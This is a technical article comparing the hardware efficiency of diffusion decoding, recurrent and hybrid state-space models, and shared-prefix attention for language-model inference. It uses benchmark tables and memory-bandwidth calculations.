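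Google DeepMind measured DiffusionGemma on a single H100 at 8-bit precision, with 4,096-token prompts. On average, a pass took 13.56 ms and produced 19.74 tokens, or 1,456 tokens per second for one request. Gemma 4, the model it came from, reached 204 tokens per second on the same chip, and 303 with multi-token prediction.

Processing 256 tokens took only 3.2 times as much GPU time as processing one. Much of the increase came from the experts, since the 256 tokens used about 84 different experts per layer instead of eight. Choosing the tokens also took longer, 3.06 ms instead of 0.56 ms.

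The next table shows Google DeepMind's scores for competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench), with the models reasoning before they answer. The last column gives the average speed for one request.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
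| Gemma 4 26B with multi-token prediction | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, on eight Blackwell GPUs | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |

DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as the best Gemma 4 setup but scores 19 points lower on AIME. Generating one token at a time with the same weights recovers most of those points. DiffusionGemma's shorter answers may explain part of the remaining gap. They average 4,001 tokens, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4, which also makes each answer cheaper.

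The comparison somewhat favors diffusion, because multi-token prediction sped up Gemma 4 by only 1.5 times here, while the same technical report reports 3 to 6 tokens per pass for the best speculative methods. A better guesser would probably close much of the gap for a single request.

The newest commercial diffusion model is Mercury 3, which the startup Inception released in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports a speed of 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia GPUs. It also reports that Mercury 3 runs four to eight times faster than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and beats them on a range of benchmarks. Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many weights as the first Mercury, so diffusion evidently works for larger models too. Inception charges $0.70 per million output tokens. The announcement doesn't give the batch size or number of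 GPUs, so the speed is a poor guide to how much hardware each token uses.

### Where diffusion stops paying

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* argues that doing more arithmetic to move less data suits modern GPUs because their compute-to-bandwidth ratios keep growing. In Google DeepMind's own tests, diffusion gave more total throughput than Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction up to about 32 simultaneous requests, but less beyond that. The team had not tuned the software for large batches, so diffusion's advantage may extend to somewhat larger batches.

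A simple rule gives roughly the same answer. With short contexts, a next-token model shares one read of the weights among the whole batch, while diffusion does P times the arithmetic for each token. The costs are equal when

batch size = vectors needed to keep the chip busy ÷ passes per block

On an H100, that is 295 ÷ 13, or about 23 sequences. Gemma 4's experts and longer prompts raise the limit, while multi-token prediction lowers it, so 23 is close to 32 partly by chance.

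By this rule, the hardware trend helps diffusion, but slowly. In each chip's shortest number format, the limit rises from 11 sequences on the V100 to 23 on the H100 and 35 on Rubin. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin's limit is 16. For diffusion with 13 passes to match a next-token model at a batch of 256, a chip would need a ratio about seven times Rubin's. If the ratio doubles every four to five years, that would take 11 to 14 years.

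Reducing the number of passes has the same effect as raising the ratio and has been much quicker. The extra training quadrupled DiffusionGemma's tokens per pass, a gain that would take eight to ten years of hardware growth at that rate.

Diffusion does better with long contexts. For the imagined diffusion version of Llama 3 8B, the batch-size limit rises to about 60 sequences at 4,096 tokens of context. Beyond about 6,500 tokens, next-token decoding spends so long reading caches that diffusion is faster at any batch size. However, speculative decoding also saves cache reads, and under the assumptions above it beats diffusion in large batches until contexts reach about 44,000 tokens. Smaller caches remove most of diffusion's advantage at long contexts. With a cache a quarter the size, next-token decoding in a large enough batch would beat diffusion up to about 73,000 tokens, and speculative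 decoding would beat it at any length.

An O'Reilly article instead bases the choice on deadlines. It recommends diffusion for requests that need an immediate answer and can't wait for a batch to fill, and argues that neither diffusion nor speculative decoding matters much for overnight jobs, because batching already makes them compute-bound. The claim about overnight jobs is about right for short texts but not for long contexts. In the 8,192-token example, a full H100 uses 5% of its arithmetic capacity, and better checking software could use more of the rest.

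Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only current trend in language models that needs just more compute, which they call "relatively easy to deliver", so they focus on improving memory and the links between chips instead. This is a judgement about what hardware designers should work on, and it doesn't imply that diffusion makes tokens cheaper. A bulk job that can fill its batch with independent samples can already use much of the spare arithmetic capacity, without redoing each token 13 times.

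## Recurrent models with a fixed-size memory

A bulk job that fills its batch with independent samples still has to store and reread a KV cache for each one, and every cache grows with every token. Recurrent models avoid this growth by keeping a recurrent state, a block of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The chip updates the state with each new token and can then discard the token, so the ten-thousandth token takes the same amount of work as the tenth.

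State space models came from signal processing and linear attention from attempts to reduce the computation attention requires, but both now decode in nearly the same way. Mamba-2 (2024), a state space model that several production models build on, shows how.

### One decode step of Mamba-2

In each layer, Mamba-2 divides its state among heads. Each head keeps a table S of d × n numbers, where d and n are usually 64 or 128. For every new token, the model computes a value v, a key k and a query q, much as attention does, plus two scaling factors, a and Δ. *ReplaySSM*, a June 2026 article about speeding up such models, writes the step in a form equivalent to

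new S = a × old S + Δ × v kᵀ

output y = new S × q

To do this, the chip first loads the old state from HBM. It multiplies every number in it by a, which makes old content fade, and adds the table v kᵀ, in which each entry is one number of v times one number of k. It then multiplies the new state by the query to get the output, and stores the new state in HBM because the states of a whole batch are too big to stay on the chip.

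After many updates, S is the sum of v kᵀ over all earlier tokens, with older tokens weighted less. Multiplying S by q gives a sum of the earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax, the step that sharpens the weights and makes them add up to one. Without a softmax, one running sum can replace the separate cache entries for each token.

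For each number in the state, the step takes five FLOPs: one to scale it down, two to add the new token's contribution and two to compute the output. If the state uses 32-bit numbers, the chip loads four bytes and stores four, so the arithmetic intensity is 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.6. *ReplaySSM* counts only the loaded bytes and gets about 1. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets about 2.5 because it assumes 16-bit numbers and counts the state only once. On any of these counts, the step can use less than 1% of an H100's arithmetic capacity. A bigger batch doesn't raise the intensity, because every sequence has its own state.

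Odemuyiwa, Owens and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Campaign Diagrams* by modeling Mamba-1 on a hypothetical accelerator. They split a layer into 24 operations and found that memory bandwidth limited most of the work, especially the state update. Keeping intermediate results on the chip and overlapping the operations made the whole workload run 4.4 times as fast, so a good part of the memory traffic is avoidable.

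### How big a fixed-size state is

A fixed-size state can still be large. Nvidia's model report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 64 heads per recurrent layer, each with a state of 64 × 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that is 2.1 MB per layer for each sequence. An attention layer of Llama 3 8B caches 4,096 bytes per token, so the state takes as much memory as 512 cached tokens. Since the chip both loads and stores the state at each step, it moves as many bytes as an attention layer with 1,024 cached tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the attention layer moves eight times as many bytes as the recurrent layer.

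A smaller attention cache raises that threshold. With DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which caches 1,152 bytes per token, the two layers move equal amounts at about 3,600 tokens. Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, likewise puts the theoretical crossover at a few thousand tokens. (Sun led pretraining of M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.)

Lahoti and colleagues timed Mamba-2 against Llama 3.2 1B, a small transformer. For 1,024 tokens, prefill and decode together took about the same time on both. The transformer took 1.6 times as long as Mamba-2 for 4,096 tokens and 6.6 times as long for 16,384.

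States are also harder to compress than caches, which DeepSeek now stores in 4 bits. Sun reports that linear attention is far more sensitive to numerical precision than full attention, and *ReplaySSM* kept its states in 32 bits even for models with 4-bit weights. Higher precision also slows updates. On an H100 with 128 sequences, Lahoti and colleagues found that a Mamba-2 update took 0.41 ms in 32 bits and 0.20 ms in 16 bits.

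### Mamba-3: more arithmetic per update

Lahoti and colleagues use the idle arithmetic units. In Mamba-2, each token adds a single table v kᵀ to the state. In the wide version of Mamba-3, v and k each become matrices with R columns. The model adds their product, which is still a d × n table, and reads the state with R queries. The state accounts for nearly all the memory traffic and stays the same size, so traffic barely grows while the FLOPs grow almost in proportion to R. A product of two matrices also makes better use of the chip's tensor cores than a single v kᵀ does.

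For a 64 × 128 head, their formulas give 2.4 FLOPs per byte for the ordinary update and 7.3 with R = 4, because the FLOPs rise 3.4-fold and the bytes by only 11%. Lahoti and colleagues describe the general increase as up to fourfold. Widening further helps less and less, because the larger inputs also take up bandwidth. For this head, the ratio never exceeds about 51 FLOPs per byte, however large R is, so widening alone would not make full use of an H100's compute.

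To test whether the extra arithmetic improves the model, they trained models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, its average score on seven standard tests, and the time its state update takes for 128 sequences on an H100. Several of the production models described below use Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design.

| Model | Perplexity | Average score | Update, 16-bit | Update, 32-bit |
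|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | – | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% | 0.257 ms | 0.423 ms |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 0.203 ms | 0.409 ms |
| Mamba-3, R = 1 | 10.35 | 56.4% | 0.156 ms | 0.399 ms |
| Mamba-3, R = 4 | 10.24 | 57.6% | 0.179 ms | 0.431 ms |

The wide model scored 1.9 points above Mamba-2. About 0.7 of that came from other changes to the update. Those changes also let Mamba-3 solve simple tracking tasks that Mamba-2 fails completely, such as checking whether a string contains an even number of ones. The wider update added the remaining 1.2 points. To keep the number of weights equal, Lahoti and colleagues had to shrink the feed-forward layers by only 6.6%.

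The two Mamba-3 rows give the fairest speed comparison, because the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet timings come from older software. Going from R = 1 to R = 4 took 3.4 times the FLOPs but made the update only 15% slower in 16 bits and 8% slower in 32 bits. Prefill became about 20% slower and training can take up to twice as long, because the chip has less idle arithmetic capacity in those phases.

Lahoti and colleagues also write that wide Mamba-3 matches Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state and so half the latency, but their timings show a smaller saving. With the smaller state, the wide update took 0.137 ms in 16 bits, a third less than Mamba-2's 0.203 ms. In 32 bits it took 19% less.

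### ReplaySSM: fewer writes to memory

The other approach cuts the traffic. Nothing uses the stored state except the next step, which loads it only to update it again. The chip can therefore leave an old copy of the state, S₀, in HBM and keep the v and k of the tokens since then in a small buffer. The current state is then

S = ā S₀ + s₁ v₁k₁ᵀ + s₂ v₂k₂ᵀ + … + sₜ vₜkₜᵀ

where ā and the s values combine the scaling factors of the steps in between. Producing a token requires only S times q, and each kᵀq is a single number, so

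y = ā (S₀ q) + s₁ (k₁ᵀq) v₁ + s₂ (k₂ᵀq) v₂ + … + sₜ (kₜᵀq) vₜ

The chip never has to build S. For a 64 × 128 head, it writes 193 numbers per token instead of 8,192. When the buffer is full, the chip merges its contents into the state and writes the state back once. The outputs are unchanged apart from rounding.

Ordinary decoding moves eight bytes per step for each 32-bit number in the state, while this method moves four on most steps. The buffer and the occasional full write offset some of the saving. With a buffer of eight tokens, a 64 × 128 head moves about 39 kilobytes per token on average instead of 66, a factor of 1.7. A longer buffer means fewer full writes but more to read at each step. For this head, a buffer of about 13 tokens minimizes the bytes moved. In tests, 8 tokens worked best for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and 16 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

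Even so, the intensity only rises from about 0.6 to 0.9, since the chip does roughly as many FLOPs as before. The method can't reach a factor of two because each step still loads the whole state.

*ReplaySSM* reports tests in vLLM with 256 sequences at a time. On the Nemotron 3 models, the state update ran 1.43 to 1.84 times as fast and the whole decode step 1.20 to 1.48 times as fast. The best speedup for a large mixture-of-experts model was 1.43 times. The largest state-update speedup was slightly more than the byte count would predict, so part of it probably comes from better software. Qwen3.5 had a smaller speedup of 1.20 to 1.27 times for the whole step. Its Gated DeltaNet layers need to read the state twice per token, so the chip has to rebuild the state each time.

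The method helps more with speculative decoding. With a KV cache, the software ignores rejected guesses, but a recurrent state already includes their effects, so vLLM stores a separate copy of the state for every guess. On the 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5, checking six tokens this way made the state update take 4.85 times as long as an ordinary one. At large batch sizes, speculative decoding was slower than decoding without guesses. With the buffer, the software undoes a guess by dropping its entries, and the six-token update took 1.27 to 1.72 times as long as an ordinary one.

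Speculative decoding then ran 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast as vLLM's ordinary decoding at the largest batches. Since the buffer also speeds up ordinary decoding, speculation alone accounts for a speedup of perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times. The buffer also let the chip hold 3.0 to 3.3 times as many sequences as it could with vLLM's speculative method, which matters for bulk sampling. However, these tests used school maths problems and, like those of Liu and colleagues, ran with random sampling switched off.

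### Hybrid models in production

When large developers use recurrent layers, they usually build hybrid models, in which a few attention layers look up exact details and the recurrent layers handle the rest of the sequence processing. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives this reason for combining Mamba-2 and attention layers in Nvidia's models, which also contain mixture-of-experts layers.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
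|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | Mamba-2 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Kimi Delta Attention | about 3 |

The largest of these is Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model of 550 billion weights.

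Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention differ from Mamba-2 in how they write to the state. Mamba-2 only adds to it, so the values of tokens with similar keys get mixed together. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Gated DeltaNet first reads the value the state already holds for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Kimi Delta Attention does the same but lets each row of the state fade at its own rate. When Yandex's team tried both in models of 5 to 15 billion weights, Kimi Delta Attention raised maths scores by about 2 to 6 points, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

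A ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer seems to be a compromise between memory and recall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reports that this ratio gave the best perplexity for Qwen3.5, while one to one wasted cache and seven to one lost recall. It concludes that the recurrent layers are the backbone, because removing them raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, compared with about 82-fold for removing attention. This is weak evidence, since removing the recurrent layers takes out three times as many layers as removing attention.

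The Qwen team trained three versions of a 25-billion-weight model for 480 billion tokens. Their average scores on nine tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning, languages and code were 53.8% for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, 51.2% for a hybrid in which most layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, and 49.9% for full attention. Replacing most of the attention layers did not lower the average score, but none of the nine tests measures exact recall over long texts.

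Hybrid models save memory only with longer contexts. *What Broke & Why* puts the memory footprint of a three-to-one hybrid at about 25% of a full-attention model's, but that figure leaves out the recurrent states. SemiAnalysis' online dashboard, *推理仪表板 / 模型*, lists Kimi K3 with 69 recurrent and 24 attention layers, and 96 heads of size 128 in each recurrent layer. If each head keeps a 128 × 128 table in 32 bits, the states take 434 MB per sequence. Latent attention in those 69 layers would take less memory up to about 5,500 tokens, and less bandwidth up to about 11,000. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 28 GB per sequence, nearly all of it for the 24 attention layers, compared with 107 GB if every layer used latent attention.

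*ReplaySSM* timed Nemotron 3 Super on a Blackwell Ultra chip with 256 sequences and found that the recurrent update took the largest share of each decode step up to about 100,000 tokens of context. The article explains that recurrent layers outnumber attention layers, attention is still fast at moderate lengths, and engineers have put much more work into attention software. In a model with bigger caches, attention would overtake the recurrent update at a shorter context. With Llama 3 8B's cache size per token, 256 sequences of 100,000 tokens would need 105 GB for each attention layer, so Nemotron's cache must be much smaller. Better software for the recurrent layers, including the buffer method, should also let attention overtake at a shorter context.

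*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newest hybrid reached 4,856 tokens per second on one Blackwell GPU while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. Nvidia measured 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5 and 1.90 times that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. All three models are hybrids, so the result is only weak evidence of how recurrent layers compare with attention.

### What a fixed-size state forgets

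Unlike a KV cache, a recurrent state has to fit the whole text into the same space, however long the text is. Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on their 1.5-billion-weight models, using texts of about 2,000 tokens. The hybrids had five recurrent layers per attention layer, and Mamba-3 here means the version with R = 1.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Mamba-2 hybrid | Mamba-3 hybrid |
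|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from web pages | 48.9 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| Extracting facts from regulatory documents | 58.4 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 71.0 | 65.9 |
| Questions about a passage | 46.6 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| Trivia questions | 67.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 64.8 |

The purely recurrent models scored about half as high as the transformer or lower on the regulatory documents, but nearly matched it on trivia questions. The wide Mamba-3 did somewhat better at extraction, scoring 36.3 and 29.3 on the first two tasks, so a model can make better use of a state of the same size by doing more arithmetic. Adding a few attention layers helped far more. The hybrids beat the transformer on both extraction tasks, though the models were small and the texts short.

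Converting an existing transformer to linear attention works worse than training a recurrent model from the start. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares many such conversions with the much simpler method of limiting the original model's attention to the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, which needs no further training. Llama 3.1 8B solved 50.8% of grade-school maths problems with full attention, 49.2% with a window of 512 tokens, and 0.6% after one of the conversions.

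The window also did better than the converted models at finding a fact hidden in 4,096 tokens of text, but both did badly. In one test, a 128-token window found 12.6% of the facts, and the two converted models found 0% and 0.2%. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left hybrids out of the comparison. The Qwen team found that Gated DeltaNet beat a short window on seven of nine tests, but their models were trained as hybrids from the start, so the two findings are compatible.

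### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax used linear attention in its earlier models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, alongside some full-attention layers, and then gave it up. M2 has full attention in all 62 layers, according to *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

Sun's main reason was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time and in MiniMax's own small models. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several separate facts. The team found a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but couldn't tell whether the match would hold in a still larger model or whether there were other weaknesses. Checking would have taken a great deal of computing, which the hybrid was meant to save. M1 had also run into serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement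 learning.

The other reasons concerned software. Sun notes that many linear-attention designs are memory-bound even in training and leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused unless engineers heavily optimize the data movement. He lists three unsolved problems for inference: storing states in low precision, speculative decoding, and prefix caching (reusing stored work when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one). A server can cut off a KV cache at any token, but a recurrent state covers the text only up to one point, so the server has to save copies at useful places.

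Sun thought all three problems solvable, and developers have since made progress on two. The buffer method makes speculative decoding worthwhile. Kimi (2026) reports that Moonshot wrote a version of prefix caching for vLLM that works with Kimi Delta Attention, and that for coding work, Moonshot's own service finds over 90% of input tokens in the cache. Progress on the third problem, weakness in multi-step reasoning, is harder to judge from outside. Moonshot ranks K3, its 2.8-trillion-weight hybrid, just behind the best proprietary models, so the weakness can't be a fixed limit of such designs. But Moonshot hasn't shown how K3 would compare with a full-attention model of the same size.

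MiniMax also tried adding sliding-window layers to M2 by further training, and performance dropped as contexts grew. According to Sun, the attention patterns a model uses to look things up form early in training, and later training can hardly change them. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes MiniMax's next model, which uses sparse attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines the two approaches, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every sparse-attention layer. Its sparse attention decodes 4.9 times as fast as full attention at a million tokens of context, measured on the attention operation alone.

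## Drawing many samples from one prompt

A recurrent model avoids rereading the text by compressing it into a fixed-size state. A model with an ordinary KV cache can also avoid most of the rereading when it draws many samples from one prompt. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so all the samples have the same cache for the prompt and differ only in their suffixes, the tokens each sample generates.

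### Three levels of sharing

Serving software can store the prompt's cache once, reuse it for later requests, and read it once per decode step for all the samples. Each of these techniques saves something different, as the earlier Llama 3 8B example shows. Suppose an H100 draws 256 samples from an 8,192-token prompt, and each sample has reached 1,000 tokens.

If every sample keeps its own copy of the prompt's cache, each sample needs 1.2 GB and only 53 fit beside the weights. vLLM's paged memory avoids the copies by cutting the cache into small fixed-size blocks and giving each sample a table that lists its blocks in order. All 256 tables can point to the same prompt blocks, followed by separate blocks for each sample's suffix. The weights take 16.1 GB, the prompt 1.1 GB and the suffixes 33.6 GB, so all 256 samples fit in 50.7 GB.

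SGLang, another open-source serving program, keeps the cache after a request ends and stores it in a tree that branches wherever two texts diverge. *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, describes how the program matches a new request against the tree so that the chip prefills only the text after the match. Prefilling 8,192 tokens takes an H100 at least 0.15 seconds. Doing that separately for each of the 256 samples would take 39 seconds, which is longer than the time needed to generate the answers.

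Neither method changes what the chip reads during decode. Ordinary attention software handles each sample separately, so it loads the one stored copy of the prompt's cache 256 times per step. The third level removes these repeated reads.

| Handling of the prompt's cache | Samples | GB read per step | Step time | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per sample | 53 | 80 | 24 ms | 2,220 |
| Stored once, read once per sample | 256 | 324 | 97 ms | 2,640 |
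| Stored once, read once per step | 256 | 51 | 15 ms | 16,900 |

Storing the prompt once lets almost five times as many samples fit but raises throughput by only 19%. Reading it once makes each step 6.4 times faster. Arithmetic intensity rises from about 16 to about 105 FLOPs per byte, and the arithmetic units are busy for 36% of the step.

### Splitting attention into prefix and suffix

*Hydragen* (Juravsky, Brown and colleagues, 2024) showed how to read the prompt once without changing the model's output. The software can't simply compute attention over the prompt and the suffix separately and add the results, because the softmax makes the attention weights add up to one over the whole text.

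Attention gives each earlier token a score a, which measures how well its key matches the query, and weights the token's value v by eᵃ. For one query, the output is

output = (sum of eᵃ v) ÷ Z, where Z = sum of eᵃ

Both sums run over all earlier tokens, so each splits into a part for the prefix and a part for the suffix. Let Zₚ and Zₛ be the two parts of Z, and let oₚ and oₛ be the results of ordinary attention over the prefix alone and the suffix alone. The sum of eᵃv over the prefix is then Zₚoₚ, and likewise for the suffix, so

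output = (Zₚ oₚ + Zₛ oₛ) ÷ (Zₚ + Zₛ)

The full result is a weighted average of two separate attention results. For each part, the software has to keep only one extra number per query, the logarithm of Z.

The split itself adds a little work, and the saving comes from the prefix part, where all samples have the same keys and values. The software can stack the samples' queries into a matrix and multiply it by the prompt's cache in one operation, which also suits the tensor cores. In the example, each cached number of the prompt is used for 256 samples. The prefix part does about 1,024 FLOPs per byte, far above the H100's ratio of 295, while the suffix part still does 4 FLOPs per byte.

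Juravsky and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama 13B, Meta's coding model, using eight A100s. They drew 1,024 samples per prompt and raised the prompt's length from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. vLLM's throughput fell from just under 5,000 tokens per second to less than 500, while Hydragen's fell by less than 15%. At best, Hydragen was 32 times as fast as vLLM.

That record dates from 2024, and the test conditions favored the method. CodeLlama 13B uses multi-head attention and caches about 800 kilobytes per token, six times as much as Llama 3 8B. Each answer in the main tests was only 128 tokens long, so the suffixes had little effect. The tests also used an early version of vLLM. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) reports a gain of about tenfold from the same method.

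The split also works with several levels of sharing. For 120 programming problems with 128 attempts each, all attempts shared the same worked examples, and attempts at the same problem also shared its description. Using both levels instead of one cut the total time by 55%, but by only 18% when the batch size was unchanged. Most of the gain came from a larger batch, which was possible because the second level freed memory.

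### What serving software does

Hydragen's test program required the user to specify which text the samples shared. Juravsky, Chakravarthy and colleagues built *Tokasaurus*, a serving program that finds shared text automatically. Before every pass through the model, it searches the current batch for the longest shared prefixes and groups the sequences accordingly. They designed it for bulk jobs, including sampling for reinforcement learning. On 128 school maths problems with 1,024 answers each, it had more than twice the throughput of vLLM and SGLang. Part of that gain came from spending less time on the server's main processor, so it's hard to say how much came from the shared reads.

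In *BatchLLM*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues sort the whole job by shared prefix before it starts. They report speedups of 1.3 to 10.8 times over vLLM and SGLang, but the largest comes mostly from saved prefill. In that test, 6,400 shuffled requests came in groups of 16 that shared 16,000 tokens. vLLM kept discarding caches it would soon need again and reused only 6% of the prompt tokens, compared with 93% for BatchLLM. In a test with shorter prompts, sorting the requests first raised vLLM's throughput from 6 to 13, compared with 18 for BatchLLM. On a real web-search job with about three queries per document, the speedup was 1.3 times, including against the January 2026 version of vLLM.

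In 2026, the common serving programs still don't read a shared prefix only once by default. FlashInfer, the attention software that SGLang uses, offers a version with several levels of sharing, but according to its documentation, more levels don't always help because merging the partial results takes time. Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote *PAT*, a plug-in for vLLM. They found that reused prefixes made up 52–75% of the cached tokens in four records of real traffic, and that ordinary attention software read 4.3 to 8.7 times as much cache as necessary. PAT cut the time for attention by about half on average, but it cut the time per token for a whole mixture-of-experts model by only 6–17%.

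*Read Once, Answer Many* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2026) found that SGLang still reads a shared document once per question at every step. The paper's method, Parallel Prompting, packs up to 64 questions about a document into one request. At each step the model generates a token for every question, and a mask stops each answer from drawing on the others. On an A100, Parallel Prompting answered 256 questions about a 16,000-token document in 12.3 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for SGLang.

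CodeLlama 7B, which also uses multi-head attention, ran 3.7 to 6 times as fast with Parallel Prompting. Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights, which use grouped-query attention, ran only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast. On one test with long documents, 18 questions per document and answers averaging 234 tokens, Parallel Prompting was slower than standard SGLang. Its code used slower attention software than SGLang's default, so a better implementation might have been faster. Much of the advantage of sharing reads disappears in models that already have small caches.

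### Long answers

The shared part of the cache stays the same size while the suffixes grow. When Zhao and Flanigan lengthened CodeLlama's answers from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the speedup on the A100 fell from 3.6 to 1.9 times. They attribute this partly to their method, which compares each query with the other answers' tokens and then discards the results. The Llama example also loses its advantage, but more slowly.

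| Tokens in each of 256 answers | GB read, prompt read once | GB read, prompt read per sample | Saving | Arithmetic busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 294 | 14× | 86% |
| 500 | 34 | 308 | 9× | 53% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 324 | 6.4× | 36% |
| 1,800 | 78 | 351 | 4.5× | 24% |

Over a 1,000-token run, the average saving is about ninefold, because the early steps take so little time. The 256 answers would take at least 10 seconds instead of 92.

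The memory fills up when answers reach about 1,870 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the weights and caches would need 84 GB, so the operator has to draw fewer samples at once. With 10,000-token answers, 47 samples fit, and reading the prompt once saves only a factor of 1.6 at the end of the run. With 32,000-token answers, 14 samples fit and the factor falls to 1.2. A shared prompt therefore helps little when a reasoning model writes long traces, unless the prompt is also very long.

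Sharing a prompt also changes when decode becomes compute-bound. With separate texts, a large enough batch of Llama 3 8B is compute-bound on an H100 only if each text is shorter than about 420 tokens. When the samples share an 8,192-token prompt, the limit applies only to each sample's suffix, and it rises to about 530 tokens because attending to the prompt adds arithmetic for each query.

Yi and colleagues argue that reading shared prefixes once becomes more valuable as chips gain arithmetic faster than bandwidth, and for short answers they are right. But at 1,000 tokens per answer, the job needs only 105 FLOPs per byte, and even a V100 from 2017 could do 139. A higher ratio would not speed up that step, because its speed depends on how fast the chip can read 256 different suffixes.

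### Attention against a recurrent state

The same byte counts show which model designs suit parallel sampling. Suppose a chip draws S samples from a prompt of P tokens, and each sample has a suffix of s tokens. If an attention layer caches k bytes per token and the software reads the prompt once, the layer reads

bytes per sample = k × (s + P ÷ S)

A recurrent layer loads and stores its whole state for every sample, however long the prompt was. With a state of B bytes, it moves 2B. The two are equal when

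break-even suffix = 2B ÷ k − P ÷ S

This break-even is calculated from byte counts, not measured. It assumes an 8,192-token prompt and uses the 2.1 MB state of Nemotron 3 Nano's recurrent layer from the previous section. The sparse row follows DeepSeek-V4, with its packed cache and selected entries. The hybrid has three recurrent layers for every latent-attention layer. The models differ in size, so small differences between rows mean little.

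| Design | MB per layer, 1 sample of 1,000 tokens | MB per sample, 256 samples of 1,000 | MB per sample, 256 samples of 10,000 | Break-even suffix, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 151 | 17 | 164 | 220 tokens |
| Grouped-query attention, as in Llama 3 8B | 38 | 4.2 | 41 | 990 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 11 | 1.2 | 12 | 3,600 |
| Sparse attention with a packed cache | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | about 370,000 |
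| Recurrent | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | – |
| Hybrid, 3 recurrent to 1 latent | 5.8 | 3.4 | 6.0 | – |

For a single sample, the recurrent layer moves a ninth as many bytes as grouped-query attention. With more than about eight samples, attention starts out moving fewer bytes, because each sample's share of the prompt reads is then smaller than the recurrent layer's traffic. With 256 samples, the two move the same number of bytes per token when each suffix reaches 1,000 tokens. Because suffixes start empty, attention moves fewer bytes in total until the answer is about twice this break-even length, or 2,000 tokens for grouped-query attention and 7,200 for latent attention.

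Published state sizes for other models give quite different break-even points. *When to Think Fast and Slow* (2026) lists 26 MB of state for a 1.5-billion-weight Mamba-2 model and 1.61 GB of cache for a multi-head transformer at 8,192 tokens. Loading and storing that state moves as much data as reading about 260 tokens of cache. The sizes in *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) give a break-even of about 1,000 tokens for a Llama-style model. Both figures are for 16-bit states. SGLang keeps states in 32 bits, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026), which would double both figures.

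In Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's larger hybrid, a recurrent layer moves as much data at each step as an attention layer reads for 16,384 tokens, by the byte counts in *ReplaySSM*. This is because the recurrent state is twice the size of Nano's and each attention layer caches only 512 bytes per token. Sharing a prompt therefore saves little traffic. With 256 samples of 1,000 tokens after an 8,192-token prompt, reading the prompt's cache once per step for all samples would cut cache and state traffic by only 9%, because the 40 recurrent layers still move 336 MB per sample at each step.

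A hybrid also has to branch its state, because each new token overwrites it. LMSYS explains that SGLang first copies the saved state into a private slot for each request. Parallel sampling is an easy case because all the samples branch at the end of the same prompt and can start from one saved state. But after the first token, the 256 copies are all different, and the chip can't combine their reads.

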